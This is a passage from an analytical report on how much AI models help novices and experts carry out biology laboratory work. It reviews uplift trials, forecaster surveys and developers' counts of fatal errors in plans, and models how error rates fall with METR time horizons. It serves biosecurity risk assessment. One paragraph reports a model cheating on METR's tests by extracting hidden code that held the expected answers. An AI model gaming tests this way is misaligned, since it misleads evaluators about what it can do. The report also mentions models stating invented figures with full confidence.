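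The one exception was the end of the second core task. Of the 22 people with models who reached an intermediate milestone, 12 finished, compared with 14 of the 18 people without models who reached it. Chance could easily explain a difference of that size, but we would also see it if models made a task easier to start without making it much easier to finish.

### Success clustered in the same people

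Nine people in the trial completed the core sequence, but only about four would have if success at one task were unrelated to success at another. Participants had to succeed at cell culture, the second core task, before trying the third, so completing the sequence meant succeeding at both. Dropouts explain little of the difference, because the expected number is still under five among people who attended nearly every session.

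As in the earlier examples of clustered errors, multiplying the separate success rates would have underestimated the overall success rate, because a few people were good at everything, or at least persistent enough to get through it.

Participants in the trial took a test of non-verbal reasoning, and those who scored one standard deviation higher had about 1.9 times the odds of succeeding at cell culture. Access to models multiplied the odds by about 1.8, so for this task it made roughly as much difference as one standard deviation in reasoning ability.

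Allowing unlimited attempts probably helped less than it might seem, because the median number of attempts in each of the last three tasks was two. The trial therefore can't show what a patient person could achieve in ten or twenty attempts.

### Whether model error was what stopped people

The claim that novices usually fail holds for the core sequence, which 94% of participants didn't complete, but not for cell culture. More than half of the participants succeeded at cell culture even with only the internet, though people traditionally learn it from a mentor. This fits Jia and colleagues' view that beginners can pick up basic laboratory skills fairly quickly.

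It is harder to tell whether model errors caused the failures. The internet group had no model, and 71 of its 76 members still failed to complete the sequence, so model error can't be the only thing that stops novices. But the internet group had to find its own instructions, which may also have been wrong or incomplete. Both groups could have failed for lack of good advice.

A small overall difference can also result from two large effects that offset each other. If a model helps ten people succeed who would have failed, and its errors cause ten others to fail who would have succeeded, the success rate is the same as it would have been without the model. Removing the errors would then produce a large gain.

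The researchers found that participants could get usable step-by-step instructions for some tasks, but that models often gave wrong answers when a task required specific details. In one task, participants with models asked for their first materials sooner than the internet group did, but they didn't ask for the right materials any sooner.

Three other findings might suggest that advice wasn't the main problem, but none of them is strong evidence:

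- **People who used models more were not clearly more successful.** The researchers tested this only for cell culture. Their estimate was that one standard deviation more use went with 1.39 times the odds of success, but the confidence interval runs from 0.71 to 2.73. That leaves room for a substantial benefit. People who are struggling may also ask more questions, which would hide a benefit.
- **Both groups rated YouTube as the most helpful resource.** Videos can show a technique that is hard to describe, so this may be a sign that participants lacked tacit knowledge. But the survey compared YouTube with each model separately, so people who relied on AI may have split their votes among several models.
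- **People with models became less impressed by them.** Between the second week and the eighth, their belief that the models were helping fell, while the internet group became more convinced that models would have helped. Participants could have been disappointed by wrong advice or by correct advice that they couldn't carry out.

### Why the trial can't separate bad advice from bad execution

The assessors graded what participants produced, and a failed sample looks much the same whether the instructions were wrong or the person made a mistake. To find the cause, someone has to read through the chat logs and laboratory notebooks. Participants with models each sent an average of 23 prompts a day, or roughly 60,000 in total over the trial. Luca Righetti, one of the trial's senior authors, lists this among the unsolved problems in an account for METR (2026) of the trial's lessons, and asks how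 researchers can search hundreds of pages for wrong advice from a model.

The re-examination by Rodriguez and colleagues shows how much the answer depends on that search. The original scoring was based on the materials people had requested, and it counted 56 of the 60 people as having chosen correctly. The 12 who succeeded were 21% of those 56, so a lack of hands-on skill seemed to be the main obstacle. Rodriguez and colleagues checked the notebooks, which recorded what people had actually used, and found that only 29 had a workable plan. The 12 who succeeded were 41% of that group.

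We can put those figures into the earlier formula by treating the plan as one step and its execution as another. About 48% of the 60 had a workable plan, and 41% of those carried it out successfully. Success among the 60 would rise from 20% to 41% if everyone had a workable plan, or to 48% if everyone with a workable plan carried it out successfully. For this task, bad plans and bad execution seem to have limited success about equally.

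This estimate is rough. People who got a workable plan from a model may also have been better at laboratory work, in which case the others would have succeeded less than 41% of the time even with the right plan. Some people who had a workable plan may also have failed because the model gave them bad advice while they were carrying out the plan.

Random assignment doesn't solve this problem, because the researchers randomized access to models, not the quality of the advice people got. The trial also had no group that received instructions checked by experts.

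### How the trial differs from a real attempt

The trial was too small to reliably detect an effect of models at the success rates it found. When planning it, the researchers assumed that 18.8% of the internet group and 40.4% of the group with models would complete the core sequence. Because the actual rates were much lower, they calculate that the trial had only a 36% chance of detecting a doubling of the odds of completion, which would have raised the completion rate from 6.6% to about 12%. The trial would have missed even a tripling of the odds more than a quarter of the time.

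The study's design made success easier than it would be outside the study. Participants didn't have to set up a laboratory or obtain equipment and materials, and the researchers had simplified some of the tasks. Participants also did the core tasks separately, so a flaw in the product of one task couldn't spoil the next. The rates of 5.2% and 6.6% for completing all three tasks are therefore probably higher than the success rate would be for someone starting from nothing and carrying out one continuous procedure.

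Other features of the trial made success harder. Someone with a year to spend would have far more than the participants' 156 hours, and could read in the evenings, post questions on forums or find a partner. The participants were also still learning to use the models. About 40% of those with access never uploaded an image, although models can use photographs to diagnose problems. Righetti, writing for METR, warns that trials may understate what models can do because they measure the model and the user's skill with it together.

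It's unclear which set of differences matters more for the overall success rate. The age of the models is a clearer problem. Most participants relied on models such as OpenAI's o3 and Google's Gemini 2.5, and GPT-5 arrived only in the last few weeks of the trial. All of these are now well behind the best available models. Because the trial tested mid-2025 AI, it can't support the claim that better models would make no difference.

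### The Los Alamos pilot

A smaller trial at Los Alamos National Laboratory in the United States had more encouraging results for the AI group. *Measuring skill-based uplift from AI in a real biological laboratory* describes the trial, in which ten employees with no experience of this kind of laboratory work had two attempts at a common three-day procedure with bacteria. Five had only the internet, and five also had OpenAI's o1, a reasoning model from 2024.

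| Outcome | Internet only | With o1 |
|---|---|---|
| Completed on the first attempt | 1 of 5 | 3 of 5 |
| Completed within two attempts | 3 of 5 | 4 of 5 |
| Final test confirmed the product | 2 of 5 | 3 of 5 |

With groups this small, chance alone would give the AI group a first-attempt lead at least this large about a quarter of the time. By the end, the groups differed by one person. The AI group's success rate was three times the other group's on the first attempt, but only a third higher after two attempts. The formula for repeated attempts predicts this narrowing.

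The results also don't show what novices could do alone, because an expert helped participants continue when they got stuck. For this reason, the researchers caution against reading much into the internet group's fairly high success rate. *Measuring skill-based uplift from AI in a real biological laboratory* recommends designs that would better explain failures, in which participants attempt every stage, even after failing the one before, and observers record the number and type of mistakes at each.

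In early versions of the study, volunteers used a ChatGPT model with voice and video that invented details about equipment, such as a red button that didn't exist. Switching to o1 seemed to solve this problem, but users then complained that o1's long answers slowed them down.

Some errors also went unnoticed until the final test. One person in each group passed every check during the procedure, but the final test didn't detect the product. Having a model made no visible difference to this, though two cases are far too few to draw a conclusion.

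### The UK government's findings

The UK's AI Security Institute (AISI), a government body that tests advanced models, has reported more positive results. According to its *Frontier AI Trends Report*, published in December 2025, internal studies found that novices can succeed at difficult laboratory tasks when they have access to a model. Those who used the model more were more likely to succeed.

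The summary gives no sample size, success rate or comparison group for this finding, so we can't tell from it how much the model helped. "Can succeed" is also a weak claim, since five of the nine novices who completed the core sequence in the Active Site trial did so without a model.

AISI reports a study of planning in which non-experts used either models or the internet alone to write a laboratory protocol (a set of step-by-step instructions). Those with models had 4.7 times the odds of writing a feasible one (confidence interval 2.8 to 7.9). A protocol counted as feasible if it scored at least five out of ten on a marking scheme, and protocols that lacked something essential scored lower. AISI had some protocols tried in a laboratory to check that the scores were meaningful.

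The 4.7 figure is an odds ratio, so the AI group was less than 4.7 times as likely as the internet group to write a feasible protocol. If 10% of the internet group wrote one, about 34% of the AI group did, which is 3.4 times the rate. If 50% of the internet group did, the AI group's rate was about 82%, or 1.6 times as high. AISI's summary doesn't give the underlying rates.

### How far the findings conflict

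These studies appear to conflict mostly because they measured different things. If most novices would fail at the lab work anyway, a model could greatly improve their written plans and still have little effect on how many complete the work. That would make AISI's planning result compatible with the Active Site completion rates.

This is in some tension with the Active Site study, whose participants also had to plan. In one task, about half of those with models produced a plan that couldn't work. The tasks may have differed in how much specific detail they required. A plan can also pass a marking scheme because it includes every essential component, but still contain a wrong choice that ruins the result.

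AISI found that heavy use went with success. Hong and colleagues found no clear link, but their estimate was slightly positive and very uncertain, so it doesn't rule out the pattern AISI saw. That pattern doesn't show that asking more questions causes success. People who get further into an experiment have more to ask about, and determined people may both ask more and fail less.

The evidence suggests that models from 2024 and 2025 gave novices a modest advantage in the laboratory, probably larger in planning and getting started than in finishing. All three sources are consistent with this. The Active Site trial should count most because it is by far the largest of the laboratory studies with published results, and because nobody helped the participants.

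### What forecasters expected

The result surprised most people who had tried to predict it. *How Well Did Superforecasters and Experts Predict Wet Lab Skill Uplift*, by Parry, Williams and colleagues, reports a survey of 77 people conducted before the results were known. The respondents were 30 superforecasters (people with a record of accurate predictions on many subjects), 30 biosecurity experts and 17 virologists.

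| Completion of the core sequence | Internet only | With models |
|---|---|---|
| Median forecast, everyone | 12% | 27% |
| Median forecast, superforecasters | 8% | 16% |
| Median forecast, virologists | 30% | 40% |
| Actual result | 6.6% | 5.2% |

The virologists' forecasts were furthest from the actual rates, perhaps because experts forget how hard their work is for a beginner. But they expected a smaller relative gain from AI than the other groups did. Their forecast of a rise from 30% to 40% is an increase of a third, very close to the ratio of 1.32 that the trial's combined analysis later gave for the core sequence. They overrated novices more than they overrated models. With only 17 virologists, though, the differences between the groups could be due to chance.

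After seeing the results, 65 of the forecasters answered a second survey and expected only slow progress. Their median forecast for the group with models was 7% if someone repeated the trial in 2026 and 11% in 2030. Those forecasts now look low, because Rodriguez and colleagues report that 2026 models give better advice. Completion of the whole sequence might rise less, because it requires success at the third core task, which only 18% of the group with models managed.

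Parry and colleagues also asked forecasters how likely it was that a human-caused disease outbreak in 2028 would kill at least 100,000 people or do a trillion dollars of damage. The definition includes laboratory accidents as well as attacks. After learning the trial's results, 26 forecasters lowered their estimates, 30 left them unchanged and nine raised them, and the median fell from 0.3% to 0.2%. If a later trial found 25% completion with models and 5% without, their median estimate would rise to 0.7%.

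### Why nobody has repeated the trial yet

More than fifteen months after the last session, nobody appears to have published a similar trial with newer models. Righetti argues that such trials should happen about every six months, and that money isn't the main obstacle. The Active Site trial cost $1.9 million, compared with estimates of $0.4 million and $2.9 million for two leading biology benchmarks. Finding people to run it was harder, since the work took a four-person team more than a year. Once researchers have recruited participants, adding another model is fairly simple.

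A more basic problem is that trials are slow. Companies often have only days or weeks between finishing a model and releasing it, and four new leading models came out while the Active Site trial was running. Righetti therefore suggests using trials to check whether quicker tests are good predictors, and relying on those tests for individual releases. If a trial later shows that a model is more dangerous than the tests indicated, its developer can tighten the safeguards. That requires the safeguards to be ready before the trial results arrive, and it doesn't work for models whose weights anyone can download, because the developer can't take the weights back.

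In the account for METR, Righetti also stresses that the trial tested only one route to harm, in which a novice uses AI to do laboratory work they couldn't otherwise do. A trial of whether AI helps teams of experts design something new would be much harder to run, because experts are more difficult to recruit and researchers can't grade original work against a known correct result.

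## Comparing novices with experts

The laboratory trials tested people with little training. Trained people might benefit more from the same model because they can tell when it is wrong. It is also plausible that novices benefit more than experts, since they have the most to learn.

"Expert" means different things in different studies. Some use leading specialists in one narrow subject, while others use biologists with a PhD in a neighbouring field.

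### Why either group could gain more

The argument that AI helps experts more than novices rests mainly on experts' ability to recover from the model's errors. In Anthropic's *System Card* (2026) for Claude Mythos 5, a document on the model's abilities and risks, chemists report that the model stated figures with equal confidence whether it had looked them up or invented them. The chemists could tell the difference only by recalculating the figures, which a beginner can't do. In tests of the later Mythos 5.1, Anthropic observed that users who knew how to challenge the model caught more of its errors, while others carried the errors forward.

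The argument that novices gain more than experts is that experts already know most of what the model would tell them. Anthropic's *System Card* (2026) for Claude Mythos Preview reports that several of the specialists who tested an earlier model independently remarked that it helped most where the user knew least. One of them added that people also have trouble recognising errors outside their own field. Users may therefore feel most helped in the fields where they are least able to judge the help.

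Both arguments can be right about the same model. Suppose a model gives correct advice on 95% of the steps in a fifty-step procedure. Without it, a novice with the internet would get 90% of the steps right and an expert 97%. With it, both accept all the correct advice, but the novice corrects a fifth of the model's errors and the expert four fifths, as in the earlier recovery calculation. If errors are independent, every error is fatal and nobody slips in carrying out the steps, the results are:

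| User | Each step right: without model | Each step right: with model | All fifty right: without model | All fifty right: with model | Absolute uplift | Relative uplift |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Novice | 90% | 96% | 0.5% | 13% | 12 points | 25 times |
| Expert | 97% | 99% | 22% | 61% | 39 points | 2.8 times |

On a single step, AI helps the novice three times as much as the expert. Over the whole procedure, the expert gains about three times as much as the novice in percentage points, although the novice's chance of success increases by a much larger factor. A test of separate questions can therefore show novices gaining more from AI even when experts would gain more on a complete attempt.

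Whether the novice or the expert gains more in absolute terms also changes as the model improves. If its advice were right 99% of the time, they would gain almost equally. With a still better model, the novice would gain more, because the expert would have little room left to improve.

### What evidence would decide between them

The most direct test would have beginners and experienced instrument makers build the same balance, with half of each group given access to the chatbot. Researchers would then compare how much the chatbot raised completion in each group.

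Researchers could investigate why one group gained more by planting known mistakes in the instructions and counting how many each group caught. If experts gain more because they catch errors, an expert with a model should produce a better plan than the model alone, and the expert's lead over the novice should shrink as the model's error rate falls. If novices gain more because they have more to learn, their gains should be largest on the steps that experts would have got right anyway, and the model should add much less for novices who already have the same knowledge in a book.

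Such a trial would have to be large. Detecting a difference between two groups' uplifts takes about four times as many people as detecting an uplift of the same size in one group. Experts also differ from each other more than novices do. One solution is to have each expert do two similar tasks in random order, one with the model and one without, and compare each person's two results.

Nobody appears to have published a laboratory trial of this kind, or any that compares experts with and without a model. In April 2026 Anthropic wrote that it was supporting longer studies of how tacit knowledge and laboratory skill affect the risk. Its published trials with PhD scientists end with a written plan, so the existing evidence comes mostly from exams and documents.

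### Novices with models against experts without them

The study by Zhang and colleagues, from the company Scale AI and the biosecurity nonprofit SecureBio, comes closest to a direct comparison. Novices worked on eight sets of biology problems and were more than three times as accurate with models as without. Four of the sets also had scores from experts working without AI, and novices with models beat the experts on three.

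On a test of practical virology, novices scored 5% with the internet alone and 28% with models, while experts scored 22%. On a test about human pathogens, novices scored 10% with the internet alone and 41% with models, while experts scored 31%. In molecular biology, experts scored higher than novices with models, by 33% to 25%.

The comparison was uneven because experts had 15 to 30 minutes for each question, while novices had ample time. Only ten novices answered these question sets. They came from fields such as English and philosophy, which makes their scores more striking, but the sample is small, and some of the study's participants had experience of testing or prompting language models.

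More importantly, no experts used models, so the study can't show which group gains more from them. The answer would also depend on whether uplift is measured in relative or absolute terms. Novices quadrupled their score on the human pathogens test, but experts could not have done the same because they already scored 31% without models.

One result supports the view that novices benefit from models because they lack knowledge. In a long planning task where everyone was given the key scientific paper, participants did about equally well without models (58%) and with them (53%). This evidence is weak because the researchers accidentally left out some of the task's instructions and some models refused to help.

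Novices with access to models also often did worse than the models did alone. On the molecular biology test, the best model scored 49% without help, nearly twice what these novices scored. Some of the gap may be because novices used weaker models. But 83% of them tried to verify the models' answers, and those who deferred more to the models tended to score higher. Novices seem to have lost more by rejecting or failing to obtain good advice than they gained by catching bad advice.

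The calculation above assumed that users accept everything the model gets right, and this result suggests that novices don't. Their checking only helps if they can tell right answers from wrong ones. The main exception was a set of very hard general questions, on which novices with models scored 28% and the best model alone scored 21%. But a few participants had found some of those questions posted online, so the novices' higher score may not have come from better judgment.

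### Fatal errors in plans by PhD biologists

Anthropic's protocol-writing trials come closer to measuring fatal errors directly. The company gave biologists with PhDs, but no background in weapons or biodefence, 16 hours to write a complete plan for a difficult, published virology procedure. Graders marked each plan out of 96 and also checked 18 points where an error would guarantee that the whole procedure failed.

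Anthropic reports the average number of fatal errors for three models. It also had Mythos Preview write five plans on its own, as an agent with extra tools. The right-hand column gives the chance that a plan would contain no fatal errors if errors at the 18 points were independent and equally likely.

| Who wrote the plan | Number of plans | Average fatal errors out of 18 | Chance of none, if independent |
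|---|---|---|---|
| Biologists with Claude Opus 4.5 | 10 | 5.6 | 0.1% |
| Biologists with Claude Opus 4.6 | 10 | 6.6 | 0.03% |
| Biologists with Claude Mythos Preview | 12 | 4.3 | 0.7% |
| Claude Mythos Preview alone | 5 | 4.0 | 1.1% |
| Anthropic's level for concern | – | 1.8 | 15% |

The group with Mythos Preview did significantly better than six biologists who had only the internet, so the model helped people who already had a PhD. But nobody wrote a complete plan, and the best plan written with Mythos Preview had two fatal errors.

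The plans didn't improve steadily with each newer model. Those written with Opus 4.6 were worse on average than those written with the older Opus 4.5, but this may mean very little. If errors were independent, the averages of two groups of ten would differ by at least one error about a quarter of the time even if the models were equally good. The conditions also differed, because the Opus 4.5 group could spread its 16 hours over four days and the later groups had three. Chance is a less likely explanation for the fall from 6.6 to 4.3, since it would produce a gap that large less than 1% of the time under the same assumption.

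The latest of these counts of fatal errors comes from a model that Anthropic had surpassed by June 2026. Anthropic's system cards for Mythos 5 that June and Mythos 5.1 in September report other exercises with PhD scientists, but no count of fatal errors. Anthropic's *System Card* (2026) for Claude Opus 5, released in July, covers only automated biology tests, because the company judged that the model did not go beyond Mythos 5.

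The five plans that Mythos Preview wrote alone are the most informative part of the trial for comparing experts with novices. They had slightly fewer fatal errors than the biologists' plans, and all of them scored at least as well as the median biologist who used the model. The agent's extra tools may explain some of this, but there is no sign that 16 hours of a PhD biologist's attention removed fatal errors that the model would otherwise have left in. Catching those errors may take a specialist in the particular procedure. Anthropic didn't include a novice group, which would have shown whether a PhD made any difference.

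### How likely a flawless plan is

The table uses the same calculation as *p*ⁿ. An average of 4.3 errors at 18 points is an error rate of 24% per point. Each point therefore goes right 76% of the time, and a little over 0.7% of plans would be flawless (0.76¹⁸). At Anthropic's level of 1.8 errors, each point goes right 90% of the time and 15% of plans would be flawless. Half of all plans would be flawless if the average fell to about 0.7 errors.

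Small improvements in the average therefore greatly increase the chance of a flawless plan. Between Opus 4.6 and Mythos Preview, the average fell by about a third, and the calculated chance of a flawless plan rose 27-fold. A trial of this size would not show most of that rise, because a dozen plans would very probably include no flawless ones at either rate.

The formula assumes that errors are independent, which is doubtful, so the true chance of a flawless plan could be higher or lower than the formula gives. If some biologists are much better than others, flawless plans will be more common. Suppose one plan in ten were flawless and the rest had 4.8 errors on average. The overall average would still be 4.3, but the chance of a flawless plan would be 10% instead of 0.7%. A group of twelve would contain no flawless plans 28% of the time, so the trial can't rule out this possibility.

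The chance would be lower than 0.7% if most plans failed at the same few points, and the spread of the results hints that they did. If errors were independent, about four of the twelve Mythos Preview plans would have three errors or fewer, but at most two did. The five plans that the model wrote alone all had between three and five errors, a narrower range than independent errors would usually produce. Both patterns could be coincidence, but we would expect them if the model tended to make the same mistakes for everyone.

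In the extreme case, every user would get the same four of the 18 points wrong and the other 14 right. No plan would then be flawless, however many people tried. But a new model that got those four points right, or a specialist who knew them, would remove every fatal error at once. An average of about four errors could therefore mean that users are very far from a sound plan or quite close to one. Error counts for each point would help distinguish these cases, though Anthropic has an obvious reason not to publish them.

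Anthropic stresses that a large gap between plan and execution would remain even with a perfect score, because the procedure is difficult for experts. In one Active Site task, 41% of novices with a workable plan carried it out successfully. If the same share applied here, a 15% chance of a flawless plan would mean a 6% chance of success. This estimate is probably too high for an untrained person, since the 41% figure comes from a single task in a well-equipped laboratory.

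However, people can correct a plan while using it. A fatal error guarantees failure only if the user follows the plan as written. Someone who learns from a failed attempt, or asks the model about an unexpected result, might remove errors one at a time. The fatal-error count describes the first draft of a plan, so it can't be used to set a limit on what a persistent user could eventually achieve.

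### Whether specialists still have an advantage

Anthropic has twice tested whether specialist knowledge matters when everyone has a language model. The task was to design a way of protecting a crop from a hypothetical engineered disease. Each biologist worked for 16 hours with a partner who was an expert in using language models.

In the exercise with Mythos 5, three teams had a specialist in plant disease and three had a general microbiologist. Two of the generalist teams beat all three specialist teams on both scientific quality and feasibility. If specialist knowledge made no difference, generalist teams would take the top two places a fifth of the time by chance, so the result isn't evidence that generalists do better. But it would be surprising if specialists still had a large advantage.

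With Mythos 5.1, two specialist teams did slightly better than three generalist teams. The graders could not reliably tell which plans came from specialists, and the best generalist team beat one of the specialist teams on every measure. Frontier Design Group, which worked with Anthropic on the exercise, thought the specialists' small edge came from catching minor technical problems and directing the model to alternatives.

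Every team in both exercises used a model, so we can't tell how large the specialists' advantage would have been without one. Seven of the nine participants in the second exercise thought the task would have been impossible without the model, but that is only their opinion. The generalists also had PhDs and a partner who knew how to get good answers from the model, which a novice working alone would not have.

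In other tests by Anthropic, people with more expertise got more help from the models. In chemistry, Mythos 5 was more useful to people the more they already knew, although it also helped chemists with no specialist background in weapons. In another test, ten PhD biologists used Mythos Preview to try to write plans for a hypothetical catastrophe. Outside graders judged that none of the plans was both much improved by the model and likely to work. Specialists who used the same model wrote plans that they themselves considered mostly workable.

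That last comparison is weakened by the fact that the specialists were judging their own plans. Expert ratings of a model can also vary widely. Of three chemists who tested Mythos 5.1, two rated it comparable to a knowledgeable specialist and the third gave it zero, the lowest possible score. An average of a few such ratings can't show how much a model would raise anyone's chance of success.

The evidence suggests that, on at least some tasks, a model can largely replace specialist knowledge when people with general scientific training write a plan. It is less clear that a model can replace the general training. Most of Anthropic's participants had that training and a true novice would not, and none of these exercises measured the difference it makes.

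### What trained groups achieved without AI

Some trained groups have failed even with correct instructions. Ben Ouagrham-Gormley, in *Rethinking the De-skilling Narrative in AI and Biological Weapons Policy*, describes two cases from the Soviet weapons programme. A Russian institute developed the weapons and sent detailed protocols and samples to other facilities for production. Staff there could not produce the weapons until the developers came to work alongside them.

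One of the facilities needed five years. The visiting team supplied the missing knowledge, but adapting the process to the new site took another three years of experiments, and the result still differed from the original.

Here *a* was about as high as written advice can make it, because the people who wrote the instructions had already made the process work. The staff were trained and had a state's resources behind them, so their difficulty must have come mostly from lacking tacit knowledge and from local conditions. This is good evidence that neither expertise nor accurate instructions are always enough, and it counts against treating a flawless plan as nearly equivalent to success.

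The two Soviet cases are less informative about how a small group with an AI model would do. The facilities were trying to produce weapons for a state arsenal, which is much more demanding than a single small attempt, and they eventually succeeded. Two cases from one country can't give a failure rate, and without a comparison with untrained people, they don't show how much the staff's training helped.

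To solve the problem, the Soviet teams needed someone who could watch their work and respond to it. A model that examines photographs and answers questions can do part of this, unlike a protocol. But it can't demonstrate a movement by hand, and the user has to show it the right thing. An expert is more likely to know what to show, which is another reason trained people might gain more from a model than from a document.

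Secret groups face problems that more scientific training may not fix. Ouagrham-Gormley argues that most covert programmes begin with little relevant expertise, and that the way they organise to avoid detection makes learning harder. Aum Shinrikyo, the Japanese cult that attacked the Tokyo subway with nerve gas in 1995, had members with graduate degrees in science, but its attempts at biological weapons failed. By contrast, the FBI attributed the 2001 anthrax letters, which killed five people in the United States, to a senior government biodefence researcher who died before any trial. If that attribution is right, long experience of the relevant work was enough for one person to cause deaths.

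These cases fit the results from Anthropic's planning trials in that general scientific training has often not been enough. The important distinction may be between people who have done closely related work and everyone else.

### The case for watching experts first

If trained people benefit earlier, tests on them could give an earlier warning. In the fifty-step example, a model whose advice is 95% reliable adds 39 percentage points to the expert's chance of success but only 12 to the novice's.

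The effect would also be easier to detect in experts. To have an 80% chance of detecting the expert's rise from 22% to 61%, a trial would need roughly 20 people with the model and 20 without. To detect the novice's rise from 0.5% to 13%, it would need roughly 60 in each group. Low success rates also made effects hard to detect in the Active Site trial. A company might therefore need fewer experts than novices, though experts are harder to recruit.

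One objection is that novices far outnumber experts, so even a small uplift for novices could lead to more successful attempts overall. That is a reason to measure both groups, but it doesn't affect which would show a change first. A better objection is that some experts could already complete the procedure without help, so a model that saves them a week may score highly for uplift while adding little danger. It would be better to study people with relevant training who lack one or two necessary skills, because a model could turn their likely failure into success.

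That group is hard to define, and results from one member may not apply to another. A microbiologist who has never done a particular technique would need different help from a technician who has done it hundreds of times but has never designed an experiment. Researchers would have to record what each participant could already do instead of relying on their qualifications.

The value of an early warning also depends on how far novices lag behind experts, which nobody has measured. In the fifty-step example, the novice's absolute gain almost matched the expert's once the model's error rate fell from 5% to 1%. If models improve that much within a year, a company that tests experts first would have less than a year to act on the result.

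## Estimating how the protection shrinks as models improve

How long novices lag behind experts depends on how quickly models stop making mistakes and how much each improvement helps over a long procedure.

A small gain in per-step reliability makes little difference in a short task. Raising it from 95% to 96% increases the chance of completing five steps from 77% to 82%. The chance of completing fifty steps rises from 8% to 13%, about two thirds more successes, and the chance of completing a hundred nearly triples, from 0.6% to 1.7%. In percentage points, the gain is largest for tasks of about twenty steps (from 36% to 44%), because a hundred-step task still nearly always fails.

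Halving the error rate roughly takes the square root of the chance of success. Fifty steps at half the old error rate contain about as many errors as 25 steps at the old rate. Completing fifty steps means completing 25 steps twice in a row, so the chance for 25 is the square root of the chance for fifty. Someone who starts with a 1% chance of success therefore gains very quickly:

| Error rate per step | Chance of success | Expected successes among 75 people |
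|---|---|---|
| Twice the starting rate | 0.01% | 0.01 |
| Starting rate | 1% | 0.8 |
| One half | 10% | 8 |
| One quarter | 32% | 24 |
| One eighth | 56% | 42 |
| One sixteenth | 75% | 56 |

This is why a protection that has seemed reliable can disappear within a few generations of models. Success is a hundred times as likely in the second row as in the first, but a trial with 75 people would often find no successes in either case. After the error rate halves twice more, a third of the participants would succeed. A series of trials in which everyone fails is therefore weak evidence that the next model will be safe too.

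Scores on short tests can also hide large gains on long tasks. Sinha and colleagues calculate how accurate a model must be at each step to complete a task of a given length half the time. A one-step task requires 50% accuracy, and each doubling of length raises the requirement, to 71%, 84%, 92%, 96%, 98% and finally 99% for 64 steps. Anyone watching only step accuracy might conclude that progress was ending, because the gains shrink from 21 percentage points to one, even though each gain doubles the length of task the model can complete half the time.

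### How the gap between experts and novices changes

In the earlier fifty-step example, the expert corrects four fifths of the model's errors and the novice corrects one fifth. In the left half of the next table, both carry out every instruction perfectly. In the right half, both also make execution errors, with the expert carrying out 99.5% of steps correctly and the novice 97%. All these rates are illustrative.

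| Advice errors per step | Expert | Novice | Ratio | Expert, with execution errors | Novice, with execution errors | Ratio |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| 5% | 61% | 13% | 4.7 | 47% | 3% | 17 |
| 2.5% | 78% | 36% | 2.1 | 61% | 8% | 7.6 |
| 1% | 90% | 67% | 1.4 | 70% | 15% | 4.8 |
| None | 100% | 100% | 1 | 78% | 22% | 3.6 |

If advice is the only source of error, the expert's advantage nearly disappears. To do as well as the expert, the novice needs a model with a quarter of the error rate, whatever level of success we choose. After a warning from tests on experts, novices would therefore reach the same result once models had halved their error rate twice.

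With execution errors included, the ratio still falls as the advice improves, but only to 3.6, and the novice never gets above 22%. Better advice alone would therefore never bring this novice up to the expert's level.

### How fast METR's time horizons are growing

If the hazard rate is constant, halving it doubles the time horizon, so METR's measurements give a rough idea of how often error rates halve. Metavert's *METR Benchmarking* lists these values from METR's data file, as it stood in October 2026:

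| Model | Release | 50% horizon | 80% horizon | Ratio |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Claude Opus 4.5 | November 2025 | 4.9 hours | 49 minutes | 6.0 |
| GPT-5.2 | December 2025 | 5.9 hours | 66 minutes | 5.4 |
| Claude Opus 4.6 | February 2026 | 12.0 hours | 70 minutes | 10.3 |
| Gemini 3.1 Pro | February 2026 | 6.4 hours | 90 minutes | 4.3 |
| GPT-5.4 | March 2026 | 5.7 hours | 54 minutes | 6.3 |
| Claude Mythos Preview (early version) | April 2026 | 17.4 hours | 3.1 hours | 5.6 |

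METR currently estimates that horizons double about every 129 days (95% confidence interval: 104 to 158). At that rate, three halvings of the error rate would take about 13 months and raise a 1% chance of success to 56%. At the seven-month doubling time that METR first reported in 2025, the same three halvings would take 21 months. The novice's lag of two halvings would last between eight and 14 months.

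Models become reliable at tasks fairly soon after they become capable of them. METR estimated GPT-5's 50% horizon at 2 hours 17 minutes in August 2025. By April 2026, the early version of Mythos Preview had an 80% horizon of 3.1 hours. In eight months, the best models went from finishing tasks of a little over two hours about half the time to finishing them at least 80% of the time.

METR published its newest results in November in *AI R&D-relevant model capabilities are improving rapidly* (Kinniment, Shetty and colleagues, 2026), which uses a longer and more open-ended set of tasks. *AI Can Now Finish a Week's Worth of Human Work* (Faisal, 2026) reports that recent models, including OpenAI's GPT-6 Astra, can finish tasks that take a person about a working week, and that the doubling time is about 3.6 months. Metavert's October list has no 80% horizon for any leading model newer than Mythos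 Preview.

The growth rate is more certain than the horizons. *Robustness check of METR's time horizon trend* (ErnestScribbler, 2026) reanalyzed the trend to allow for uncertainty in how long people take to do the tasks, and the doubling time never changed by more than 10%. But a systematic error in the human times could make every horizon 2.3 times too long or too short. The human times are least reliable for the longest tasks. When METR (2026) enlarged its set of tasks in January, it had measured human times for only five of the 31 longest and relied on estimates for the rest.

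Cheating is a newer problem. METR (2026) found that OpenAI's GPT-5.6 Sol often exploited flaws in the tests, for example by extracting hidden code that gave the expected answer. Metavert reports that the model's 50% horizon is about 11 hours if cheating counts as failure, 71 hours if METR leaves those runs out, and more than 270 hours if cheating counts as success. METR doesn't consider any of these figures robust. The lowest is probably the most relevant to someone following instructions, because exploiting a flaw in a test wouldn't help them assemble a balance.

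### What is known about reliability above 80%

To complete a fifty-step procedure half the time, a person needs each step to go right 98.6% of the time. The relevant horizon for a single piece of advice is therefore closer to the 99% level than to the 80% level. Nobody has measured the 99% horizon well. METR explains that measuring it would require many more tasks, most of them very short, and that a few faulty tasks could distort the result.

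Any estimate has to extend the curve beyond the data. For the early version of Mythos Preview, a constant hazard rate implies a 99% horizon of about 15 minutes. With the falling hazard rate that Ord later accepted, the horizon would be less than a minute. The six measured ratios in the table fit the falling rate better. Their median is just under six, while a constant rate predicts about three and the falling rate predicts between six and seven.

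A mixture of easy and hard tasks could produce the same ratios, so this doesn't mean the model makes a mistake every few minutes. For a novice, it matters whether their procedure contains easy or hard tasks, and a horizon averaged over many tasks doesn't show this.

METR expects horizons at higher reliability to grow at about the same rate, because the 50% and 80% trends are similar. If so, the 99% horizon will also lengthen quickly, but from a much lower starting point. Ord calculated in 2025 that it would reach any given length about four years after the 50% horizon did. With a doubling time of 129 days, the delay is a little over two years if the hazard rate is constant, and about three and a half years if it falls.

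### Why software tasks are weak evidence about physical work

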